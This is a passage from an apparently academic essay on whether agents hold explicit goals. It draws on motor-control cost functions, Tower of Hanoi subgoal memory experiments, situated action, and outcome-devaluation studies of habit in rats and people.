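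Changing the dynamics can distinguish the two costs. Suppose a new force pushes the hand away from the target, more strongly the further away it is, so that x′ = 1.5x + u. For the original cost, with q = 4 and r = 1, the best gain is now 4. Keeping the gain at 2 would still bring the hand to the target, but at twice the cost. An agent that computes its policy from error and effort should therefore change its gain, while one that only has the rule should not. An agent might also arrive at the new gain by trial and error, but a cost that predicts behaviour in a setting it wasn't fitted to has at least done more than summarise the data.

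### Working back from movements to costs

In inverse optimal control, researchers assume that recorded movements are optimal and search for the cost that the movements minimize. Different costs can predict similar movements, and researchers who infer an animal's rewards from its choices face the same difficulty. Berret and colleagues therefore needed a task in which different costs would predict clearly different movements. They asked 20 people to look at a tall vertical bar, close their eyes and quickly touch it with a fingertip. The participants could touch the bar at any height, so the cost had to predict where the hand would end up as well as how it would get there. Each person made 20 reaches from each of five starting postures.

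The search covered eight quantities that people minimize when they reach, according to earlier theories, including hand jerk, energy, muscle effort and joint acceleration, and every weighted mixture of them. A computer tried a set of weights, calculated the movement that minimized the weighted total, compared it with the recorded movement and adjusted the weights. For 15 of the 20 people, the best-fitting mixture consisted mainly of energy and joint acceleration. On average, energy made up about 40 per cent of the total and terms for the smoothness of joint motion about 35 per cent.

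The mixture predicted movements better overall than any single cost, but joint acceleration alone was better at predicting the height at which people touched the bar. Its error was about 5 cm, compared with 8 cm for the mixture and 11 cm for energy. The mixture best predicted the shape of the path. From some postures, the acceleration cost predicted paths that bent too far one way, and the energy cost predicted paths that bent too far the other way. Averaging two opposite errors can give a path close to the real one even if neither cost plays any part in producing the movement.

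Berniker and colleagues ran the kind of transfer test that the simple controller suggests. Eight people pushed and pulled on a fixed handle to steer a cursor that behaved like an 80 kg mass as it crossed a screen in 1.7 seconds. The closer the cursor finished to a target, the more points they earned. In some blocks of trials, the middle of the screen was the edge of a virtual cliff, and a strong force pulled the cursor down if it slipped below. In others, random noise also shook the cursor. The points for landing on the target never changed, so a person's trade-off between points and effort should have stayed the same.

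The researchers fitted each person's cost in the plain setting and used it to predict how that person would move in the other settings. The predictions matched the overall pattern. In the plain setting, the cursor peaked at about 2.6 cm above the middle of the screen for both the people and their models. With the cliff and the strongest noise, people kept further from the cliff, peaking at 10.0 cm on average, while their models peaked at 11.7 cm. But in every setting, each person differed significantly from their own model on at least one of four measures. Of the 32 comparisons in each setting, 19 showed a significant difference in the plain setting and between 25 and 29 did in the others.

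Berniker and colleagues drew no conclusion about whether people have a stable cost function. This seems right, because the models already failed 19 comparisons in the setting where the researchers had fitted them, and the failures elsewhere may only mean that people's cost functions are not quadratic. But the experiment shows that a high correlation between a person's path and an optimal one is weak evidence for the cost function behind the person's path, since the average correlation for position was at least 0.88 throughout.

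The body's mechanics can also make it hard to tell which cost function explains a movement. *Body Mechanics, Optimality, and Sensory Feedback* (Sharif Razavian, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2023) studied a task like carrying a full cup of coffee. Eleven people used a robotic handle to move a virtual cup with a ball rolling inside it, and on some trials the robot pushed back for 20 milliseconds. In a simulation that treated the arm as a mass driven by a force, minimising effort produced two peaks of speed, while minimising jerk produced one. When the simulation included a spring and a damper to represent the springiness of a real arm, both cost functions produced very similar movements and fitted the human data equally well.

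The researchers suggest that the brain's control principles "may be fundamentally unobservable" because the mechanics of the body filter them out. One task can't establish that, as they partly acknowledge, and their best model needed an extra mass of about 17 kg, which they tentatively attribute to the trunk and legs. But there is independent evidence that the springiness matters. After an unexpected push, the cup's acceleration peaked within 5 milliseconds of the push ending, too soon for even the fastest reflex. For those few milliseconds, the arm opposed the disturbance without measuring anything, as the lake with an outlet does.

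Recent studies have reanalysed the reaches to a bar with faster methods. In *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues allowed the weights on seven costs to change during the movement. For one of the original participants, the average error in the joint angles fell from 10.4 degrees with fixed weights to 5.6 degrees with eight successive sets of weights. The same group extended the method to 15 participants in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They found that joint acceleration dominated and energy mattered little, contrary to the earlier result from the same experiment. They argue that the earlier errors were so large that many mixtures of costs would have fitted equally badly, so the data may not have been enough to identify energy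 as a cost.

A similar worry applies to their own result. In the 2026 study, the weights could change every two samples, so the cost could easily describe the movement without explaining it. In the extreme, it would become the cost that penalises departures from what the person did. The best reply is that a single schedule of weights for all participants and postures still predicted some reaches well. From one starting posture, the error was 7.8 degrees, compared with 16.2 for the older fixed weights. From another, it was 18.0, compared with 20.2. So people seem to share a pattern of acceleration during a reach, but this does not mean they have a cost function that changes on a schedule.

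### Changing the policy in the middle of a reach

If people compute their policy from a cost, they should be able to change that policy when the task changes, and there is good evidence that they can do so quickly. *Continuous evaluation of cost-to-go for flexible reaching control and online decisions* (De Comite, Lefèvre and Crevecoeur, 2023) models earlier experiments in which a target changed shape after the hand had set off. When a narrow square became a wide rectangle, a sideways push to the hand mattered less, because the hand could finish anywhere along the rectangle. People began to correct such pushes less about 150 milliseconds after the change, and they corrected them more when a rectangle became a square.

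The model reproduces this by recalculating the feedback gains during the movement, although the researchers put in the 150-millisecond delay by hand. The strength of people's corrections varied with how fast the target narrowed. This is harder to explain if people instead switch between two stored policies, one for wide targets and one for narrow targets, though it does not rule out a larger set of stored policies.

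The model also covers decisions to switch targets. At each moment it compares the cost-to-go for the available targets, with a penalty for those with smaller rewards, and steers the hand toward the one with the lowest total. A push can move the hand to a region where a different target has the lowest total. A weak push takes longer to do this, so the model predicts that people will take longer to switch after a weak push than after a strong one. De Comite and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed their earlier data. This timing is better evidence that people compare costs than a well-fitted path would be, because it follows from how the model makes decisions.

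Aymar de Rugy and colleagues reported the opposite kind of result in *Muscle Coordination Is Habitual Rather than Optimal* (2012). They recorded the electrical activity of people's wrist muscles, calculated the force that those muscles would produce, and used it to move a cursor. They simulated a paralysed muscle by leaving it out of the calculation. People responded by increasing the activity of all their muscles, including the one left out, although it would have been more efficient to use only the muscles that still helped. They also kept using a muscle whose simulated force the researchers had made very noisy. De Rugy and colleagues suggest that the nervous system learns and recalls patterns of coordination that are good enough.

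The two sets of results are compatible if the nervous system recalculates how strongly to correct the hand for each target but divides the work among the muscles out of habit. In that case, the single cost function that theorists write down for the whole movement would partly describe a computation and partly summarize old habits. With much longer practice, people might have found the efficient pattern. That would show that learning can improve coordination, but not that people work out the best pattern from a cost function.

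### Predictions in place of costs

Active inference, a theory that Karl Friston and colleagues developed, replaces the cost function with predictions. In *Predictions not commands* (2013), Rick Adams, Stewart Shipp and Friston proposed that the motor cortex sends the spinal cord a prediction rather than a command for how hard the muscles should pull. It predicts the signals that sensors in the muscles would send if the arm were making the intended movement. At first the prediction is false, because the arm is still at rest. Reflexes in the spinal cord then contract the muscles until the signals match the prediction, much as a thermostat runs the heating until the room reaches the set temperature.

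The brain could also remove the mismatch by accepting that the arm is not moving. To avoid this, it has to briefly give less weight to the evidence that the arm is at rest. According to the theory, this is why touches and movements feel weaker to people when they produce them themselves.

Replacing costs with predictions is a small change mathematically. If the predicted position of the hand is normally distributed with mean g and standard deviation σ, the negative log probability of finding it at x is (x − g)²/2σ² plus a constant. That is a quadratic cost with a weight of 1/2σ², so a more confident prediction has the same effect as a stronger preference. We can rewrite almost any cost as a prediction, so we cannot tell from observing a reach which of the two the brain uses. The theories differ in their accounts of the signals that travel down the spinal cord.

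Active inference does make the target an explicit goal. The prediction is an internal state that represents an outcome, and the reflexes use it to bring that outcome about. It functions as a goal because it stays in place until the arm has moved, whereas an ordinary belief is supposed to change when it does not match the world. Calling it a prediction may seem odd, since the brain has strong evidence that it is false.

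Brain recordings also support the target better than the cost. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (Almani, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that neurons in sensory areas carry detailed information about the state of the limbs, and that some pathways appear to carry copies of motor commands. A system that estimates its own state would need both. When monkeys reach from a central point to one of several targets, the combined activity of neurons in motor areas forms distinct clusters for different targets. If the movement is delayed, activity that predicts it persists through the delay.

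The most direct evidence that an animal uses such a state comes from mice that waited before licking left or right. Researchers disturbed the activity of a motor area during the wait. On some trials the activity recovered and the mouse licked the correct side. When the mouse licked the wrong side, the activity had switched to the pattern for that side. Licking is much simpler than reaching for a cup, but we would expect this result if the activity specified what the animal was about to do. None of these findings concerns a cost function. Almani and colleagues note that models based on optimisation can reproduce movements but cannot predict how groups of neurons in each brain region affect those movements.

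### From wanting a drink to moving a hand

The person reaching for the cup also intends to drink, and would give this as her goal if asked what she was doing. The intention can take part in her reasoning, so she may decide not to drink if she learns that the coffee is cold. But the intention does not specify how far to open her fingers. Philosophers and psychologists call the states that settle such details "motor representations". *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention* (Shepherd, 2017) discusses a puzzle about how intentions and motor representations connect, which Stephen Butterfill and Corrado Sinigaglia named the interface problem.

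They argue that an intention has a propositional format, like a sentence, while a motor representation has a different format suited to controlling the body. Both can specify outcomes, and in successful action the outcomes match. The match is not an accident, so something must explain it, but neither format translates into the other in any obvious way. An experiment with skilled typists, who averaged 68 words a minute, shows how much intentions and motor representations can differ. The typists became much slower and less accurate when they had to type only the letters that belonged to one hand. They could intend to type a word and type it fluently without knowing which hand typed which letters.

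Butterfill and Sinigaglia propose that the intention points to the motor representation. Someone can say "Follow this route!" while pointing at a line on a map, without describing the route in words. Likewise, an intention might have the content "do this", with a motor representation supplying the "this". Myrto Mylopoulos and Elisabeth Pacherie object that the agent must still pick out the right motor representation, which seems to require the translation the proposal was meant to avoid. They suggest instead that people have concepts of the actions they can perform, and that each concept depends on a motor schema, a general pattern for a type of action. Shepherd replies that the schema still needs details, such as where the cup is, and that these must somehow get from the intention into the motor format.

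The dispute also concerns whether motor representations are about outcomes or only about movements. Butterfill and Sinigaglia hold that they help to direct an action at its outcome. Jason Stanley and John Krakauer give them a smaller role, holding that knowledge guides a skilled action while the motor system makes the movements smoother and less variable.

Shepherd draws on experiments in which people steer a cursor to a target without seeing their hand, while a computer rotates the cursor's path by 45 degrees. In a study by Pietro Mazzoni and Krakauer, people made a few reaches and then learned about the rotation. They aimed 45 degrees to one side and immediately hit the target, but their later reaches drifted away from it. In a longer version by Jordan Taylor and Richard Ivry, with 320 trials instead of 80, people eventually changed their aim again and removed almost all of the error.

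The drift occurs because part of the motor system learns from the difference between where the cursor should have gone, given the person's aim, and where it went. That difference remained even when the cursor hit the target. There are two goals here, by the test for a controlled variable. The person tries to keep the cursor on the target, while the adaptation process brings the cursor closer to where she aims, even when that moves it off the target. So this part of the motor system does respond to an outcome, in that it compares an expected result with an actual one, but not to the outcome the person intends.

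Shepherd argues from these results that intentions don't simply defer to motor representations, since people used what they knew about the rotation to override the motor system. He proposes that some intentions have both formats at once, and that people can combine the two rationally. The intention to pick up the cup would then be partly a thought about the cup and partly a specification of the grasp. This would explain why the two usually match, but the same problem arises within the intention, where something must still keep both parts about the same cup.

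## A person solving the Tower of Hanoi

People often have to work out the steps of a puzzle, which they don't do when reaching for a cup, and they can sometimes say what they intend to do several moves ahead. The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a set of disks of different sizes, which start stacked in order of size on one peg, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to rebuild the stack on another peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a disk on top of a smaller one. The French mathematician Édouard Lucas devised the puzzle in 1883, and Blech lists studies of children, old people and patients among its later uses in psychology.

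To move the largest disk, the solver must first shift the whole tower above it to the spare peg, and afterwards she must shift that tower back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one. Three disks take at least 7 moves, four take 15 and five take 31, or 2ⁿ − 1 for n disks. There is only one shortest solution, so if we assume that a solver wants the tower on the third peg and is good at the puzzle, we can predict every move she will make. We could predict much less about a hand's movements from the goal of reaching a cup. But this doesn't tell us which of several possible methods she uses to find the moves.

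### A stack of subgoals

The standard account of problem-solving comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Its most basic concept is the state (Anderson, 1993). In the Tower of Hanoi, a state is an arrangement of the disks on the pegs, and an operator is a legal move, which turns one state into another. The states and operators together make up the problem space. With three disks there are 3³ = 27 states, because each disk can be on any of three pegs and the disks on a peg can lie in only one order. *Problem Solving as Probabilistic Inference with Subgoaling* treats the three-disk puzzle as finding a route on a map with 27 places.

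Newell and Simon thought that people rarely search such a map blindly. In the late 1950s, they and Cliff Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver, a program that used a method they called means-ends analysis. The program compared the current state with the goal, picked out a difference between them and looked for an operator that would reduce it. If something prevented the program from applying the operator, it made removing the obstacle a subgoal and used the same method on that.

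A program that works like this needs to store its unfinished goals. It keeps them on a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first to come off. The program adds each subgoal to the top of the stack, works on whichever goal is on top, and removes that goal when it is finished. It then resumes the goal underneath.

Disks 1, 2 and 3, numbered from smallest to largest, start on peg A and have to end up on peg C. The first goal is to move disk 3 to C. Disk 2 is in the way and has to go to B, because C must stay clear. Disk 1 is in the way of disk 2 and has to go to C, which it can do at once. The second column of the table shows the goals on the stack before each move. Each move achieves the last goal in its row.

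| Move | Goals on the stack, newest last | Another way to choose the move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to C, 2 to B, 1 to C | smallest disk, from A to C |
| 2 | 3 to C, 2 to B | the only other legal move |
| 3 | 3 to C, 1 to B | smallest disk, from C to B |
| 4 | 3 to C | the only other legal move |
| 5 | 2 to C, 1 to A | smallest disk, from B to A |
| 6 | 2 to C | the only other legal move |
| 7 | 1 to C | smallest disk, from A to C |

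These goals are explicit, since the program reads them to choose its moves. If someone changed "2 to B" to "2 to C" after the first move, the program would try to put disk 2 on C, find disk 1 there and start moving it off.

### The same moves without subgoals

The last column of the table describes a method that produces the same seven moves without any subgoals. The person first moves the smallest disk one step round the pegs, always in the order A to C to B and back to A. On the next turn, they make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. They alternate between these two steps until the puzzle is solved. With an even number of disks, the smallest disk goes round the other way.

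This is the move-pattern method. The solver has to remember which way the cycle runs and whether she has just moved the smallest disk. She never has to think about clearing a peg or moving disk 3. She may well want the tower on C, but once she has chosen the direction of the cycle, she uses that goal only to decide when to stop.

In *The Functional Equivalence of Problem Solving Skills* (1975), Simon compared this method with three others. A solver can memorize the list of moves, use a stack of subgoals, which he called goal recursion, or use what he called a perceptual strategy. In the more sophisticated form of the perceptual strategy, she finds the largest disk that is out of place, then the largest disk that prevents it from moving, then whatever prevents that disk from moving, and so on until she finds one that is free. She moves it and starts again from the new arrangement. She has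 goals, but she only has to remember the latest one, because she can work out the others again by looking at the disks.

All four methods solve the puzzle, and in that sense they are functionally equivalent. In Marr's terms, they are different algorithms for the same top-level task. They differ in how much the solver must remember, how much she must look at the disks and what she can do with an unfamiliar puzzle. Rote learning resembles Dietrich's device that looks up products in a table. Seven correct moves are therefore no evidence that a person set any subgoals.

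### Telling the methods apart

We can distinguish the methods by starting the puzzle from an unusual position. Suppose disk 3 is already on C with disk 1 on top of it, while disk 2 is on A. A solver who uses subgoals sees that disk 2 has to go to C and that disk 1 is in the way. She moves disk 1 to B, disk 2 to C and disk 1 back to C, finishing in three moves.

The move-pattern method begins with the same two moves, but then moves disk 1 from B to A instead of to C. Next, disk 2 moves to B, disk 1 to C and disk 2 to A, which restores the starting position. Someone who kept to the pattern would repeat these six moves forever. She would probably notice the repetition, but she would then have to choose her moves another way.

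Researchers can also ask people to think aloud. Newell and Simon inferred people's strategies from transcripts of what they said while solving problems. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, counts this among their most innovative practices and says researchers abandoned it as work on problem solving declined in the early 1990s. If a solver says disk 3 must go to C and disk 2 must therefore go to B, she has named two goals that the move-pattern method never uses. People can be wrong about why they acted, but if they state a plan before moving, researchers can check whether their moves follow it.

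Transcripts can also show a strategy changing. In 1979 Yuichiro Anzai and Simon analysed the words of one person who solved a five-disk puzzle several times in a single session. At first she did little to guide her search beyond avoiding wasteful moves. Later she named the disks that had to move in turn, and eventually she talked about moving whole pyramids of disks. Her overall goal was the same throughout, so no one could have worked out from that goal alone which method she was using at a given time.

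Pauses are a third kind of evidence. Anderson, Kushmerick and Lebiere reported how long people took over each move, and *Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) later analysed the times for solutions with the fewest possible moves. With four disks, people took 9.7 seconds over the first move, 6.6 seconds over the ninth and 5.4 seconds over the thirteenth. Every other move took between 2.0 and 3.1 seconds.

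The solver's subgoals explain when she pauses. Before the first move, she works out how to free disk 4, which involves goals for all four disks. Disk 4 reaches its place on the eighth move, so before the ninth she plans for the remaining three. Disk 3 reaches its place on the twelfth, so before the thirteenth she plans for only two. Each pause is shorter than the last because she has fewer disks to plan for. Someone using the move-pattern method might hesitate at the start to choose the direction of the cycle, but would have no reason to take almost three times as long over the ninth move as over the seventh.

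However, the experimenters had guided people towards goal recursion. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that suitable instructions can more or less guarantee that people use goal structures. They also consider whether the subgoals they observed merely reflected the puzzle's logical structure, and suggest testing people on tasks whose similar structure is harder to see. The pauses are good evidence that people can solve the puzzle with subgoals, but we can't infer from them how many people would do so without such guidance.

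### A goal that has to wait

The solver in the three-disk trace sets the goal of moving disk 3 to C before her first move and achieves it on her fourth. If she stores the goal in the meantime, it should behave like something in memory. People lose their place and go back to the wrong task, whereas a computer's stack keeps every item intact and in order until the program needs it.

Psychologists nevertheless put perfect stacks into their theories of the mind. Altmann and Trafton trace this to a reasonable shortcut. Early researchers were studying how a problem's structure shapes the order of people's steps, so they assumed that people could always recover an earlier goal. Later researchers treated this assumption as a discovery and used it to explain other findings, such as people's good memory for things they intend to do. The argument for a stack was that people can solve problems with nested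 goals, so they must store goals in nested order in their heads. Dennett warned against this kind of inference, from an orderly pattern of behaviour to an orderly copy of it in the head.

John Anderson and Scott Douglass tested memory for goals in 2001 with Tower of Hanoi problems that took 15 moves. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) summarise the results in *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*. Forming and storing goals affected how long people took, but retrieving them mattered most. People were slower when they had to retrieve a goal. The longer ago they had formed it, the slower they were and the more likely they were to have forgotten it. Anderson and Douglass reproduced these results in a simulation that stored goals as ordinary memories. They concluded that people don't need a separate goal stack, whether perfect or fallible.

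Altmann and Trafton thought that this simulation still relied too much on the idea of a stack, because each subgoal contained a pointer to the goal above it. The simulation could forget a goal but could not retrieve the wrong one. In their own model, goals compete. Each goal has an activation, and the most active one directs what the person does next. The activation is

m = ln(n/√T),

where n is how many times the person has brought the goal to mind and T is the time since she formed it. Random noise is added to this value.

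Altmann and Trafton assume that a person can bring a goal to mind about ten times a second. If she concentrates on a new goal for 1.5 seconds, then n = 15 and its activation reaches about 2.5. If she then turns to other things, its activation falls to about 1.6 by the time the goal is ten seconds old. A newer goal that has just had its own 1.5 seconds will be clearly more active. But if she had spent three seconds on the old goal, its activation would still be about 2.2, and the noise could more often make her retrieve it by mistake. So the model predicts that people should spend some time fixing a new goal in memory, but not too much.

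The person needs a reminder to return to the old goal. Altmann and Trafton propose that the disks provide it. She looks at a disk when she decides where it should go, so she associates the disk with that peg. When a later move uncovers the disk, seeing it raises the activation of the goal.

They fitted the model to the times for each move, and it accounted for 99 per cent of the variation with four disks and 95 per cent with five. A model with a perfect stack fitted the times equally well, so the times could not show which kind of memory people have. But the stack model never made a mistake, while people did. Without adjusting their model any further, Altmann and Trafton used it to predict how many moves people would need on average:

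| | Fewest possible | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four disks | 15 | 17.7 | 19.2 |
| Five disks | 31 | 50.6 | 53.5 |

Altmann and Trafton call these predictions remarkably accurate, since both are within 10 per cent of the observed totals. The totals make the model look slightly more accurate than it is, because they include the moves that every solution requires. The model predicted 2.7 unnecessary moves for four disks, where people made 4.2, and 19.6 for five disks, where people made 22.5. But it correctly predicted that the five-disk puzzle would cause a disproportionate number of mistakes.

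They also tested whether the model needed its stored goals by disabling retrieval, so that the simulation had to plan again from the largest misplaced disk unless a rule of thumb gave it a move. This is very close to Simon's perceptual strategy. With four disks, disabling retrieval made little difference, except that the simulation was too slow on the fifth move. With five disks, the simulation was much too slow on at least four moves and accounted for only 52 per cent of the variation. The result suggests that people store subgoals and go back to them when the puzzle is long enough, although people may replan faster than the simulation does, in which case replanning would fit better.

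Even the complete model does not use a stored goal for every move. On even-numbered moves, it follows a rule against moving the same disk twice in a row, which leaves only one sensible option. After moving disk 2, half of the time it puts disk 1 on top of it. Both shortcuts resemble parts of the move-pattern method, so a single solution can combine moves that come from subgoals with moves that don't.

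Hodgetts and Jones studied how interruptions affect people carrying out a plan. They used the Tower of London, a related puzzle in which the disks are all the same size and the solver has to copy an arrangement shown on the screen. In their first experiment, they interrupted people on 8 of 25 trials, just before the fourth move of a six-move problem. For 6 or 18 seconds, people had to choose words from a list to describe their mood. People then took longer than normal to make the fourth move, and the delay was greater after the 18-second interruption.

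More complex interruptions also caused longer delays. Hodgetts and Jones point out that Anderson and Douglass's model would not predict this, because goals in that model fade only with time. Altmann and Trafton's model does predict it, because a more complex task brings more goals that compete with the old one. But a complex task might also stop people from rehearsing the next move, so the finding does not show that competition is the cause. Longer interruptions do not always do more harm. In an earlier study by Gillie and Broadbent, people playing a computer shopping game coped as well with almost three minutes of mental arithmetic as with 30 seconds.

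The case for an explicit goal is stronger here than it was for the arm's cost function. A subgoal such as "3 to B" takes time to form and gets harder to retrieve as it ages, and if the person retrieves a different subgoal instead, she makes the wrong moves. If the subgoal were only an accurate summary of her moves, it could not take time to form or become harder to retrieve. This evidence is about subgoals, though. We learn much less from the experiments about how she stores the goal we would ascribe to her first, solving the puzzle, because she can work out that the largest disk belongs on C by comparing the puzzle with the finished arrangement.

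### How much of the plan is in the surroundings

Simon warned against assuming that complicated behaviour needs a complicated plan. His example in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) was an ant walking home across a beach. Its path is irregular and hard to describe, but the ant is only heading roughly for home and turning aside at obstacles. The complexity of the path comes mostly from the beach, and Simon thought that much of the complexity of human behaviour likewise comes from people's surroundings.

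A person who solves the Tower of Hanoi by the perceptual strategy is rather like the ant. She seems to be carrying out a long plan, but she chooses each move by looking at the disks. How many goals a person stores in memory depends partly on how easily she can see the display. When Morgan and Patrick (2013), in *Paying the price works*, made the target arrangement of a four-disk puzzle harder to see, people planned more in memory and solved the puzzle in fewer moves.

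In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman criticised the idea that a plan controls an action the way a program controls a computer. Someone about to take a canoe through rapids may plan to keep left, pass between two rocks and then cut across to the right. Once she is in the rapids, she responds to the current with whatever skill she has. The plan helps put her in a good position to use that skill, but it does not specify her strokes. Suchman called plans resources for action, and called action "situated" because it depends on the circumstances people are in.

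Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, turned this view into computer programs. He argued against a theory, published by the psychologists Miller, Galanter and Pribram in 1960, that a person with a goal selects a plan and then executes it, much as a computer runs a program. Agre thought this theory made ordinary life look like a series of problems in a hostile world. He believed that the world is mostly benign, that activity is mostly routine, and that people manage by improvising. They may use plans, but at each moment they decide afresh what to do.

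Deciding afresh at each moment would be slow if people had to repeat all their reasoning. Agre argued that one moment usually resembles the last, so most of the reasons for acting stay the same. One of his programs recorded which reasons each conclusion depended on, and revised only the conclusions whose reasons had changed. He called this process a running argument.

Another program, David Chapman's Pengi, played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. Pengi represented things by their relation to the player and their part in what the player was doing, for example as "the bee that is chasing me", instead of tracking each bee individually. The same rule applied to whichever bee was chasing the player, so Pengi could choose sensible moves from the current scene without planning the rest of the game.

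Alonso Vera and Simon replied in *Situated Action: A Symbolic Interpretation* (1993) that systems like Pengi still use symbols. They used "symbol" to mean an internal pattern that stands for something and that the system uses to decide what to do. When Pengi registers that a bee is chasing it, something inside the program stands for that bee and affects the next move. They added that symbolic theories had never required a system to ignore its surroundings or to plan everything in advance.

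They seem to be right about Pengi, but only because they define a symbol very broadly. A thermostat's sensor reading stands for a temperature and controls a switch, so it would presumably count as a symbol too. Agre had already made a similar complaint, that anything people do looks like planning if one describes it in the right way.

More important for our question, a symbol need not be a goal. Pengi's pattern for the bee stands for something already on the screen, while a solver's subgoal "3 to B" stands for an arrangement that does not exist yet. A system could choose good moves using many symbols for things already present, without storing any outcome, so showing that it uses symbols would not show that it has explicit goals.

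Agre would probably object to using the Tower of Hanoi as a model of human action, since he complained that anyone can invent toy problems that sound like parts of everyday life. The puzzle is unusually hard to solve by improvising, because the solver often has to move a disk off the peg where it belongs. Making breakfast in one's own kitchen rarely requires anything like that. The kettle is where it was yesterday, each step leaves what the next one needs in view, and a person could finish with very few of the stored subgoals that a five-disk puzzle seems to need.

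## A lever pressed for food that has lost its value

Someone who has made breakfast in the same kitchen for years may fill the kettle on a morning when she doesn't want tea. On other mornings she fills it in the same way, and we would say she does so because she wants tea. We can predict her behaviour well on that assumption without knowing whether wanting tea helps to produce it. To test this kind of claim in rats, psychologists change how much an animal wants an outcome, then see whether it still does what used to bring that outcome about. They call this outcome devaluation.

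A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. Edward Tolman thought the rat learns that pressing leads to food. Edward Thorndike thought the food only strengthens a link between the lever and the movement of pressing it, so the rat learns nothing about what pressing brings. Drummond and Niv (2024) explain that the two theories make contradictory predictions. If Tolman is right, the rat should press less once it no longer wants the food, or once pressing no longer produces any. If Thorndike is right, a change in the food's value should make no difference until the rat has pressed again and gotten a different result.

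### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. They then made the rats ill after eating one of the foods, to give the experimental group an aversion to the food they had earned and the control group an aversion to the free food. When the rats returned to the lever, the experimental group pressed it less than the control group. Illness in general can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill. Adams and Dickinson also confirmed afterwards that the two aversions were about equally strong.

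The lever delivered no food during the test. Otherwise a rat could have pressed out of habit, tasted the food, disliked it and then pressed less, which would have looked like foresight. Without food in the test, the rats had to combine what they had learned in training, that pressing produced the food, with what they had learned from their illness, that the food had become unpleasant.

Adams reported in 1982 that after more extensive training, rats kept pressing the lever despite their aversion to the food. Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it changes with the value of its outcome, and habitual if it doesn't.

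### A value worked out and a value stored

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that goal-directed and habitual actions come from different computations. A goal-directed rat plans. It predicts that pressing will bring a pellet, that going to the food tray will then get it the pellet, and that the pellet is worth a certain amount to it now. This computation is model-based, because it uses a model of what leads to what. In the simplest case,

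value of pressing = chance that pressing brings food × present worth of the food.

A habitual rat uses a model-free computation, which needs only a stored number for each action in each situation. In a simple version, the rat corrects the stored value V after each press by the rule

V := V + a(r − V),

where r is the reward that followed and a is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The version that Daw and colleagues simulated also keeps track of how uncertain each stored value is.

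Suppose that the food is worth 1, that pressing always produced it in training, and that a is 0.2. The illness lowers the worth of the food to 0 for the experimental group and leaves it at 1 for the control group. Suppose also that the planner revises its estimate of the chance of food at the same rate of 0.2. The value of pressing is then:

| | Planner, control | Planner, experimental | Stored value, control | Stored value, experimental |
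|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After the illness | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After three presses without food | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| If those presses had brought food | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.51 |

The illness leaves the stored value at 1, because the illness didn't follow a lever press. In a test without food, the stored value falls equally in both groups, so it can't make one group press less than the other. If the lever had delivered food during the test, the stored value would have fallen only in the experimental group, and rats acting from habit could have looked as if they were planning.

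At the end of training, both computations give the same value. Someone taking the intentional stance would say that each rat wants the food and believes that pressing will bring it, and would predict both rats correctly as long as the food kept its value. Powers's test disturbs the quantity that a system may be controlling. It would not help much here, because the two computations differ in how they respond when the outcome's worth changes.

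The planner has an explicit goal, since it uses one state that stands for the food and another for the food's present worth. The habitual rat's stored value for pressing is high because pressing used to bring food, but nothing in that value stands for food, and any equally good reward would have produced the same number. An interpretivist can accept this contrast, because ascribing a desire for food to the habitual rat no longer predicts its behavior once the food is spoiled. Until then, only a realist has reason to say that the two rats differ.

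### Why practice can produce a habit

Evidence also comes from studies of rats with brain damage, which Daw and colleagues review. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, learn to press fairly normally but don't form the habit. Even after long training, they press less for food they have come to dislike. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, keep pressing for such food even after only moderate training. A single process that became more rigid with practice would not easily explain both results.

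Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain acts on whichever estimate of an action's value is more certain, the one it gets by planning or the one it has stored. Planning makes better use of limited experience, because one new fact about the food changes the value of every action that leads to it. But each step of looking ahead adds some error that recalling a stored value does not, so with enough practice the stored value becomes the more reliable guide to actions several steps from the reward.

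This also explains why some actions remain goal-directed after long training. Going to the food tray is one step closer to the food than pressing the lever, and rats that press out of habit may still visit the tray less when they dislike the food. Daw and colleagues admit that the evidence for this is less persuasive, because the effect in the experiment they use was significant only when the researchers combined several groups of rats. Rats that can perform two actions for two different foods also stay sensitive to the foods' value. In the model, their experience is split between the two actions, so the stored values are less certain. The simulations reproduced all these patterns, but Daw and colleagues had built the model to account for them and did not try to match the exact rates of pressing.

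Long training doesn't always produce a habit, even with one lever and one reward. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had pressed for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less after drinking alcohol than after drinking sugar solution. Over time, some rats became less sensitive to the change in value and others became more sensitive.

### People pressing for snacks

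Researchers have found it much harder to produce habits in people. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit, Kindt and colleagues knew of only one study that had done it through long training (Tricomi and colleagues, 2009). In that study, 31 people pressed keys for M&Ms when one pattern appeared on a screen and for Fritos, a corn snack, when another did. Some practised for one day and others for three. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer found it pleasant and went back to the keys, which no longer earned any food. The snack's loss of value affected the three-day group less than the one-day group.

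De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits through practice and failed each time. In one experiment, people practiced pressing a pedal to avoid an electric shock to the wrist, for either 6 or 99 trials. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. The people who had practiced more were no more likely to keep protecting that wrist.

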